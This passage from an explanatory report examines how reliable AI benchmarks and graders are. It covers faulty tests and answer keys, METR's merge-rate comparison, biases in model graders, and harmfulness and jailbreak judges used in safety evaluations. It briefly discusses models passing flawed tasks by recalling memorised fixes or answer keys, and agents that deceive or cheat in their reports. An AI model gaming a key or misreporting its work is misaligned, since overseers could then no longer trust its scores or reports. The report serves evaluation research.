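- tests that check too little, so that incomplete solutions pass;
- instructions that point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The estimate of about 30% may be too low, because neither the investigating agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. It may also be too high, because the engineers saw only flagged tasks, so nobody knows how often they would have called a sound task broken. The two reviews also disagreed about lax tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%.

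Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model also passed some tasks with other faults, such as a requirement missing from the instructions. It may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code or reproduced the project's original fix from its training data. It is therefore hard to tell whether the faults made the score too high or too low overall, and their net effect may have changed during the eight months.

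### Passing the tests and getting merged

Even a fair test suite checks only part of what programmers care about. The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to add proposed changes to the official code, which is called merging. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with the automated grading of SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, all widely used Python projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

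The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but to ignore the absence of new tests, which the agents had not been asked to write. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, but METR told them the code had passed a set of tests.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. This shows how much discretion maintainers have. On average, they judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to being acceptable, but they often disagreed with earlier decisions about whether the last details were good enough.

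METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted human-written changes, because even a perfect agent would be unlikely to do better. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. The automated score needed no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests. Adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after adjusting for how often they reject human work, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

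METR's adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, the adjusted rate in the example would be 41% instead of 50%. METR's intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human changes, the usual 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rate could be from 42% to 62%. The gap is still large under any of these assumptions.

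Only some of the maintainers' rejections are evidence that the tests were wrong. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else, and those changes are false passes by the benchmark's own standard. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. A change can therefore solve the problem without being ready to merge. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, which the automated score doesn't measure.

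The evidence about the trend is weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could easily be chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than automated scores. METR calls this part of the result only suggestive.

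METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from the maintainers and submits an improved version. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only one round of feedback, or better instructions at the start. METR therefore claims only that readers will overestimate an agent's usefulness if they take a score of 60% to mean that it can resolve 60% of real problems, not that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code.

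METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This is reassuring, but with so few problems the true rate could be as high as about 19%. If many tests were too strict, the gap between the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance rate would be narrower, because maintainers would accept some of the changes that the automated score counts as failures.

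### Wrong answers in the key

Answer keys for difficult exam questions are often no more reliable than software tests, even though exam questions usually have one right answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and other institutions audited six physics benchmarks, one of which consisted of 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

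The auditors looked at the 98 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed eight of these failures to the model, four to the grader and 86 to faults in the benchmark, such as a wrong reference answer or a missing assumption. At least 43% of the physics questions were therefore defective, and the share could be higher because the auditors didn't examine the other 104. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

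Because so many questions are faulty, a physicist who answered every sound question correctly would score only about 57%, plus any points from happening to match the key on faulty ones. A forecast of the top score on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore partly a forecast of how often models will repeat the mistakes in its answer key.

After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise was built into the method. If a model gets no credit on 86 of 202 questions, deleting them raises a score of 47.3% to 82.3% without re-marking any answers. The auditors also left in any faulty questions that the model had passed, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high, but it is probably still much closer to the truth than the original.

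Their evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, is stronger. The auditors checked every question, whether or not the model had got it right. They repaired 29, removed one, and used the same model grader before and after these changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. But the auditors could see the models' answers, which may have influenced what they accepted as the right solution.

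Many of the repairs supplied an assumption that the author had taken for granted. One problem in a third benchmark, CritPt, is to find the lowest energy of a magnetic system, but its wording leaves open which of two standard conventions defines the strength of the interaction. The resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A specialist who always uses one convention might never notice that the problem has two answers.

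In other benchmarks, the questions and keys were fine but the grading program failed to credit some correct answers. In PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt6)$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball. The program gave no credit because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt6P/18$. The auditors attributed 40 of the 56 PHYBench failures they examined to the grader and three to the model.

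Nobody outside the CritPt project can see its official answers, so the auditors worked out their own. Using these answers and the original question wording, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol 82.6% on 56 problems, compared with its published score of 32.3% on the full set of 70. The 14 problems they did not cover may explain some of the gap, but they can't explain most of it. The official key, the official grading or the auditors' work must be badly wrong, and readers can't check which without access to the official answers.

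### When the model knows more than the key's author

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. Each had a definite answer that would be hard to guess, and a typical one would take a world expert up to a day. The researchers first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, the specialists' own solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. The corrected solutions showed that Astra had answered all of these problems correctly.

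With web search, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Each uncorrected mistake in the answer key would have lowered its score by two percentage points. The researchers also expanded the answer key for two problems whose instructions hadn't fully specified a convention. The one problem Astra failed, which no other model solved either, required an equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers said the intended solution involved some play on the terms in the question.

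The same key becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose 5% of its answers are wrong. Assume also that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's and that the two never give the same wrong answer. The table shows the effect on three models with different true accuracies.

| True accuracy | Score against the key | Disagreements where the model is right and the key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 7% |
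| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |

A grader who trusts the key in every dispute will usually be right about the weakest model and usually wrong about the strongest. The strongest model's score is still only five points too low, but anyone who reads its "failures" to learn about its weaknesses will mostly find mistakes made by the key's author.

A faulty key can also reward the wrong model. Under the same assumptions, a perfect model scores 95%, while a model that has memorised the key, errors included, scores 100%. A score above 95% is therefore a reason for suspicion. Ansari and colleagues point out that training a model on such questions penalises correct reasoning whenever it leads to an answer that is not in the key.

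When a strong model disagrees with the answer key, an expert can recheck the problem. This worked in TheoPhysEval, but a convincing derivation can persuade experts of a wrong answer. Experts also tend to check only where the model and the key differ, so they miss mistakes that both share. Such mistakes are a real possibility because some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. For most of the problems, though, the answer is a number that would be hard to guess, so two solvers reaching it separately is strong evidence that both are right.

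Agreement among models is a weaker check, as Hasanbeig and colleagues found with spreadsheet tasks. They revised rubrics after comparing solutions by three models from two companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5). AI reviewers audited 19 of the revisions and found that the benchmark's reference spreadsheet was wrong in 11. The reviewers judged 11 revisions to be improvements and four to be regressions. In one of the regressions, the revised rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

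GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid part of the problem by using the human's work as a standard of comparison. A model can do better than the human, and a mistake in the human's version doesn't automatically count against the model. But this only works while graders can recognise work that is better than their own. For calculations like those in TheoPhysEval, they would often have to redo the work to be sure. Having a second expert solve all 50 problems without seeing any other answer could take up to 50 days of specialists' time. Rechecking only the disputed problems takes a few days, but misses any errors the author and the model share.

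## Language models as graders

Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every output a model produces, so many developers use a language model instead. A model grader can mark thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few, and it can apply criteria that exact matching can't, such as whether a reply explains a risk clearly.

### From prompt to verdict

The developer writes a prompt that contains the original question, the output to grade, the criteria, and instructions for giving the verdict. The criteria may be a reference answer, a rubric, or just a request to choose the better reply. The grader writes a response, and a program extracts the verdict and adds it to the score.

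In pairwise grading, the grading model compares two outputs and picks one or calls a tie. In single grading, it gives one output a pass, a fail or a number, often from 1 to 5. Pairwise grading ranks models but doesn't show whether either output was good.

Small details of the grading procedure can affect the score. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), models read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and write a brief analysing the military problem. Experts wrote 74 to 170 requirements for each scenario. The grader, GPT-5.6, gets the brief and the full list of requirements but not the documents. It returns only the requirements that the brief fails, each with quoted evidence and a reason. Every other requirement counts as a pass, so the brief gets credit for any failure the grader misses.

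The list also includes mistakes that a brief should avoid, and the rule has the opposite effect on these. A mistake counts as avoided only if the grader lists it, so the brief loses points if the grader accidentally omits one. This may be one reason why, in a trial against four military planners, the grader found the most serious kind of mistake in 45% of cases, while a majority of the planners found it in only 9%. The trial included only 22 such cases, and some items were worded the wrong way round, which the researchers corrected before running the benchmark.

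Developers also decide how many criteria the grader sees at once. Some send one criterion per request, so that a good impression on one point doesn't influence the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three graders with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric at once. Sending the whole rubric cut the cost by almost half for two of them and did not change the study's main conclusions.

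The temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, also affects how consistently it grades. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of one. Companies also sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the same prompt may give different verdicts a few months later.

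### Agreement with people

Developers usually justify a model grader by showing that it agrees with people. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models made by nine companies. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between pairs of chatbot replies, the graders agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.38 to 0.51. Each grader's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement.

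Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, can't explain all of it. If the three possible verdicts (first reply, second reply, tie) were equally common, two graders would agree a third of the time by luck, and 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% figure excludes comparisons the experts called ties, while the reported kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from graders picking a winner where the experts saw none. This matters much more when a developer is comparing two similar models than when one reply is clearly better.

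A grader that matches people's preferences may still be bad at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues also tested the graders on JudgeBench, where one reply in each pair is objectively right. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, were practically tied on MT-Bench, but GPT-5.4 had nearly twice the kappa on JudgeBench.

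The result also depends on which people the developer compares the grader with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert becomes easier with every expert added to the panel.

Averaging can make model graders look better too. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, the average score from three model graders had a correlation of 0.78 with the average from three people. The paper calls this at least as high as the agreement among the people themselves, whose individual scores had a correlation of about 0.71. But an average of three scores contains less noise than a single score. If two individuals correlate at 0.71, the averages of two separate panels of three people should correlate at

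$$\frac{3 \times 0.71}{1 + 2 \times 0.71} \approx 0.88$$

The model graders did well, but a second panel of people would probably have done better.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a grader is. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, warns that a grader that is consistently harsher or more lenient than people by a constant amount can correlate well with them while giving very different marks. Suppose people give four exam answers 48, 52, 54 and 70 points, with a pass mark of 50, and a grader gives each answer five points less. The correlation is perfect, but the grader fails two of the three answers that people passed.

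Even experts often disagree, which limits how well any grader can match them. The four planners in the MA-Bench trial had an average kappa of only 0.43 with one another, and GPT-5.6 averaged 0.40 with them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.6 "grades like a fifth credentialed planner". That is slightly generous, because when they compared each planner with the majority of the other three, the planners averaged 0.52 and GPT-5.6 averaged 0.46. They had also used this sample to choose the grader and its instructions, so its agreement on new verdicts might be a little lower.

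### Order, length and numbering

Position bias is a tendency to favour the reply in a particular position, such as the first. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing the graders each pair of replies in both orders. A grader without this bias would choose the first position half the time, so they defined the bias as how far a grader's rate of choosing it was from 50%. The bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

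The last two were also among the most consistent graders in the study. On a reliability scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time, Flash scored 0.988 and Qwen 0.992. The scale measures only consistency, so a grader that always chose the first reply would score 1 regardless of whether its choices were right.

A low position bias can also be misleading, because it is a net figure. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points, but swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts. The changes mostly cancelled out, and some were probably random. The average share of changed verdicts rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell to about 2%. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in many of the models, so these figures may not hold in normal use.

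Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.01 or less between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 graders. Studies from 2023 had reported much larger effects. The new result covers only one prompt format, and the correlation can't fully separate length from quality, because a grader that overvalued length could still show no correlation if the longer answers tended to be worse.

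Longer answers can also earn more points from an unbiased grader, because they have room to meet more requirements. In MA-Bench, the rank correlation between a model's typical answer length and its score was 0.70 without a word limit and 0.26 with a limit of 3,000 words. Removing the limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1.

In single grading, the numbers on the scale should only be labels for the descriptions beside them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the numbers and keeping the descriptions the same, so "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". On a five-point scale, subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it back, and the result should match the score given under the original rubric.

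Some scores would differ anyway because graders aren't perfectly consistent. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the original rubric twice and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where each $A$ is the share of outputs that got exactly the same score in both runs. On a set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores with the original rubric but only 80.8% with the reversed one, a drop of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4's scores matched after reversal about as often, 81.9% of the time. But it had repeated only 86.2% of them with the original rubric, so reversal accounted for a drop of only about 4 points.

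Kim and colleagues tested seven graders on five benchmarks. Reversing the scale so that 1 was the best mark lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations, and in 30 the drop exceeded the 2 points they allowed for noise. The largest drop was 33.3 points, for Gemma on a ten-point scale. The measure treats a one-point change in score the same as a nine-point change, so this drop doesn't mean that a third of Gemma's scores were badly wrong. People might also make mistakes on a reversed scale.

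Still, a developer who sees only the original scores can't tell how much they depend on the numbering. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the original score and the converted one, which takes a second round of grading. They found the averages agreed with human judgments about as well as before.

### Whether graders favour their own answers

A grader shows self-preference when it scores its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. This is hard to measure because those outputs may be better than the alternatives. A strong model could prefer its own answers to a weak model's 90% of the time and be right in every comparison.

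Raw comparisons don't consistently show that language models favor their own outputs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own outputs 0.86 points higher on average than other models', while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Graders still responded to labels that presented an answer as their own or as another model's, so developers should at least remove the names.

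Other researchers use questions with known answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, divide a grader's bias into two parts. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer really is better. Let $r$ be how often it chooses its own answer in those cases, and $u$ how often it chooses its own answer when the other one is better. Then

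$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-r)$$

The first part is the credit the grader gives its own wrong answers, and the second is the credit it withholds from its own correct ones. With $a$ at 70%, $u$ at 40% and $r$ at 90%, the bias is 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. The second part cancels most of the first in the total, so studies of self-preference concentrate on $u$.

But a high $u$ has an innocent explanation. These are questions that the grader itself got wrong, so it may simply be unable to recognise the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues control for this in four steps:

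1. They take a question that the grader answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. They have the grader compare its own wrong answer with the correct one, and record the probability that it picks its own.
3. They replace the grader's answer with a wrong answer from a different model and repeat the comparison.
4. They subtract the second probability from the first.

The second comparison includes none of the grader's own answers, so mistakes there can't come from self-preference. Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers to competition mathematics problems 54.1% of the time, but it also chose other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time, which leaves 20 points of possible self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, 35.5% of the time, and the same subtraction leaves 0.3 points.

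Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and ordinary grading errors accounted for about 90% of the self-preference originally measured. In two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose an inferior summary if they had written it than if another model had.

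On the other side of the dispute, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of nearly equal quality, so a consistent preference in one direction suggests bias. Across 20 models, more capable graders were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Having the graders assess several aspects of each answer separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. This method depends on the paired answers being equal in quality, and an automated procedure chose the pairs without human labels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies preference for a grader's model family, also cites work that still found such a preference after adjusting for quality.

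A model may prefer its own wrong answer because it made the same mistake again while grading. The control doesn't test for this when the other model's mistake is unrelated, so Roytburg and colleagues also tried using only answers that were wrong in the same way as the grader's. The results were similar but less precise.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Roytburg and colleagues still found self-preference in many of the larger models, including 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU. The dispute is over how much of the graders' error counts as self-preference. A grader that often accepts wrong answers from every model makes scores unreliable but gives its own model no advantage. Developers can reduce that problem with a more capable grader or a reference answer. A grader that is more lenient toward its own model's answers can move that model up a ranking, and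 the obvious remedy is to use a grader from another company.

Most of the models in Roytburg and colleagues' study are several generations old. MA-Bench provides more recent evidence by comparing pairs of graders from different companies. It measured how much more generous one grader was than the other toward its own family, then subtracted how much more generous that grader was toward all the other models. The results ranged from −0.029 to +0.005. The −0.029 means that Claude Opus 5, compared with GPT-5.6, was slightly stricter with Claude models than with the rest.

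That is far smaller than the 0.27 gap between the best and worst models on the main leaderboard, but Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 were only 0.009 apart. The method compares graders with each other, so it would not detect a preference that both graders share.

### What the rubric contributes

If the criteria are clear enough, it may hardly matter which model applies them. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The graders were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, two fairly cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations also wrote the answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet and one with the official answers, where the examiners had published them. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99%.

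Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between grading models explained 0.2%. Most of the rest came from individual graders being stricter or more lenient on particular answers. More expensive models gave much the same scores, and Lin found no preference for longer answers or for answers from the grader's own model family.

The 0.2% figure overstates how interchangeable the graders were. Scores varied widely between questions, so any difference between graders looks small as a share of the total variation. The figure also reflects only each grader's average strictness. On questions with detailed marking levels, the highest and lowest of the six marks for the same answer typically differed by about 9% of full marks.

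Lin then regraded twelve of the questions with parts of the rubric missing. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed reliability, which went from 0.88 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the graders are fully interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. The paper counts the official answer as part of the rubric, so its title is accurate by that definition, but nearly all of the rubric's effect on reliability came from the official answer.

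This is good evidence for using cheap model graders when a trusted answer exists. It is weaker evidence for using them on tasks without one, which are often the reason for using a model grader. On six questions with no published marking criteria, the graders gave nearly every answer about the same mark, and Lin had no human marks for comparison. If an official answer were wrong, as many answers in the Humanity's Last Exam key appear to be, six graders could apply it reliably and all give the wrong verdict.

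In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) worry more about rubrics. They collected verdicts from a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on replies to HealthBench's medical questions. They trained a classifier to predict those verdicts from the text of each criterion, without showing it the question or the reply. The classifier did clearly better than chance and scored above 0.8 out of 1 on some measures.

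That doesn't prove the grader ignored the replies. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, so anyone could guess that more replies will "recommend seeing a doctor" than will give an exact dose. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In one, another model wrote a reply that met a criterion and one that violated it. The grader's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the reply but reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for replies by Gemma and 32.2% for replies by Llama.

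Some of these failures may come from the model that wrote the test cases, which could have produced replies that only partly violated a criterion. The grader was also small and about two years old, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current models. But the failures would be easy to miss in ordinary use, because a grader that gives the same verdict even when the criterion is reversed would still look reliable if most replies deserved that verdict.

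### Shared mistakes

A common way to check a model grader is to repeat the grading with models from other companies. In MA-Bench, graders from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which company's grader the researchers use, but it could still be wrong, because the three graders might make the same mistakes.

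The three models agreed more with each other than with the majority of the planners. Their kappa with each other was 0.61 to 0.70. Their kappa with the majority of the planners was 0.54 for GPT-5.6, 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5.

Rao and Callison-Burch directly studied the mistakes that graders share, using 5,003 verdicts on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. They compared their main graders, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a "decision model" that doesn't write text and only returns a probability for each permitted answer. One might expect a model that works so differently to make different mistakes.

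On the 84 graded-scale cases where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). The expected rate for unrelated errors was about 50%, after allowing for how often each grader gave that answer to other outputs with the same criterion and human score. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answers 94.8% of the time. With a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

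"Wrong" here means different from the human label, and the labels aren't perfect. Several people had graded the output in 72 of Jev's 84 errors, and they had disagreed with one another in 62 of those cases. In another dataset, which contained ratings of chatbot replies, always guessing the same rating matched the human ratings 60% of the time, more often than any of the three language models did. Some of the verdicts counted as shared errors may therefore be defensible, or even better than the labels.

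Whichever explanation is right, the graders' opinions aren't independent. On all seven sets of graded scales, the graders agreed with each other more than with people. This limits what a panel can achieve, since a vote can't correct a mistake that every panel member makes. Rao and Callison-Burch found no case in which a panel's median score was significantly better than the score from its most accurate member.

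A cheap grader that passes uncertain cases to a more expensive one can only beat the expensive grader if it is right in some cases where the expensive one would have been wrong. The researchers tried many such combinations, and almost all gained less than 3 percentage points over the best single grader, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. Most of the combinations saved money.

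### How a model settles vague criteria

A grader has to decide what the words in a rubric mean before applying them, and the verdict usually doesn't record that decision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's test for political bias in ChatGPT. A model grader looks for problems such as one-sided coverage, using a rubric with terms like "objectivity", "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently. If ChatGPT gives three paragraphs to a majority view and one to a minority view, one reader may find that proportionate and another biased.

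When a rubric is ambiguous, a model grader picks one interpretation and returns a score. Any reason it gives may present that interpretation as the rubric's plain meaning. Two people who disagreed about what "appropriate coverage" means would probably notice and discuss it, and the developer could then clarify the rubric. When a single model applies one reading thousands of times, no such disagreement arises, so the developer may never learn that the rubric was unclear.

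Definitions help when a term has several meanings, but they leave borderline cases. MA-Bench handles these by instructing the grader to fail a brief on any requirement it doesn't clearly satisfy. In one example, the requirement was to explain how protecting civilians would weaken a government. The brief listed the government's weaknesses in one section and proposed releasing evidence of killings in another. The grader failed it because it never made the connection. A more generous reader might have given credit, but the instruction makes the grader's reason clear.

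Rao and Callison-Burch may have found a case of silent interpretation in the scoring of essays by English learners. Human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two of five levels, while none of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. The top level for grammar is labeled "native-like", which a grader could take to mean almost flawless. The human raters may have followed more lenient conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. The researchers call this explanation exploratory, and it doesn't account for the Decider model, which was given the same criteria and matched the human scores about as often as the human raters matched each other.

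Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method, developed for content moderation, for finding unclear criteria. A model judges each case several times, using differently worded versions of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, people review the case and decide whether the policy needs rewriting. A benchmark developer could do the same with a rubric, but this would only reveal terms that the model interprets inconsistently. If the model read "native-like" as "flawless" under every wording, the verdicts would all match and nobody would review the case.

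## Verdicts on harm, misbehaviour and danger in safety evaluations

Model graders work best with a trusted reference answer, which safety evaluations rarely have. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes them as tests of whether a model did the right thing with a particular input. In one of its examples, a user asks for the right dose of a drug. A precise answer could prevent an overdose or help cause one, and a refusal could send the user to a worse source. Anthropic uses the verdicts from these evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs.

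The criteria are also unusually loose. "Harmful" has several meanings, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that choosing one still leaves judgment calls. A grader who counts only emotional harm must still decide how upsetting a reply has to be. "Deceptive" and "cheating" can also involve a judgment about motive, because a false statement in an agent's final report may be a lie or a mistake.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

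Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs, and a grader catches every case but also flags 2% of clean runs. In 10,000 runs, the grader rightly flags 100 and wrongly flags 198 (2% of 9,900). The published rate is 2.98%, about three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

Grader errors also distort comparisons between models. If the next version misbehaves half as often, the published rate falls only to 2.49%. As with benchmark scores, a change in the grader's error rate can look like progress. If the next version misbehaves as often as the first but the grader flags only 1% of its clean runs, the rate falls to 1.99%, which looks like a bigger improvement.

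Someone can remove the false alarms by reading the 298 flagged runs. Misses are much harder to find. If the grader catches only 80 of the 100 real cases, the other 20 are among 9,722 unflagged runs, and a person who reads 500 of those at random should expect to find about one.

### Harmfulness graders

A harmfulness grader decides whether a model's reply to a request gave harmful help. The crudest graders search for fixed phrases. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that one such grader labelled less than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A language model grader did far better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 against a person who labelled 185 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts.

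Other language models have done much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four graders on 596 replies that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained to detect harm, and the others were small general-purpose models. Three further studies checked their own graders against people:

- *SARSteer* (2025) is about making models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests.
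- *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) is about how the language and tense of a request affect safety.
- *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) is about agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks.

The percentages below follow from the counts and rates that the four studies published.

| Grader | Harmful according to people | Harmful according to the grader | Harmful replies missed | Safe replies flagged |
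|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 45% | 53% | 3% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45% | 36% | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 8% | 83% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 45% | 3% | 94% | 1% |
| *SARSteer* | 37% | 45% | 2% | 14% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 72% | 66% | 13% | 13% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 10% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 21% | 34% | 1% | 17% |

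The first four graders judged the same replies, so a developer could have reported that 3% or 53% of them were harmful, depending on the grader. The three general-purpose models are about two years old, and current ones would probably miss less.

When a grader makes more errors in one direction than the other, researchers often treat its score as a bound on the true rate, but the direction of the bias can change with the share of harmful responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and concludes that its rates of harmful responses are too low. That 9.6% is a share of all 270 responses, including the safe ones. Among the responses that experts found unsafe, the grader missed about 13%, and it wrongly flagged about the same share of the safe ones. Misses outnumbered false alarms only because most of the sample was unsafe. For a model that gives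 harmful replies 10% of the time, the same error rates would produce a score of about 20%, so the score would overstate the true rate.

*Remembering More, Risking More* was meant to measure how much riskier memory makes an agent, and its grader overstated the difference. Memory raised the share of unsafe replies by 11 percentage points according to the human labels, but by 20 according to the grader, because the grader flagged safe replies almost four times as often when the agent had a memory. The paper calls its rates upper bounds, which is fair only for each rate taken separately.

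Such a shift could reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent with memory gives unsafe replies 10% of the time and one without memory 15%. With the error rates in the table, the grader would mark about 25% of the safer agent's replies unsafe and about 18% of the other's. A grader that treated both agents alike would rank them correctly. It is hard to say how often such reversals happen on published leaderboards, because a comparison on one fixed set of replies doesn't show them.

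The same problem weakens an argument in *SARSteer*. Its grader overestimated risk, so the paper concludes that the benefit of its method is, if anything, underestimated. That would follow if the method left the false alarm rate unchanged. But the grader tended to flag safe replies for mentioning a dangerous topic, so a method that produced shorter refusals could remove those mentions and improve the score more than it improved safety.

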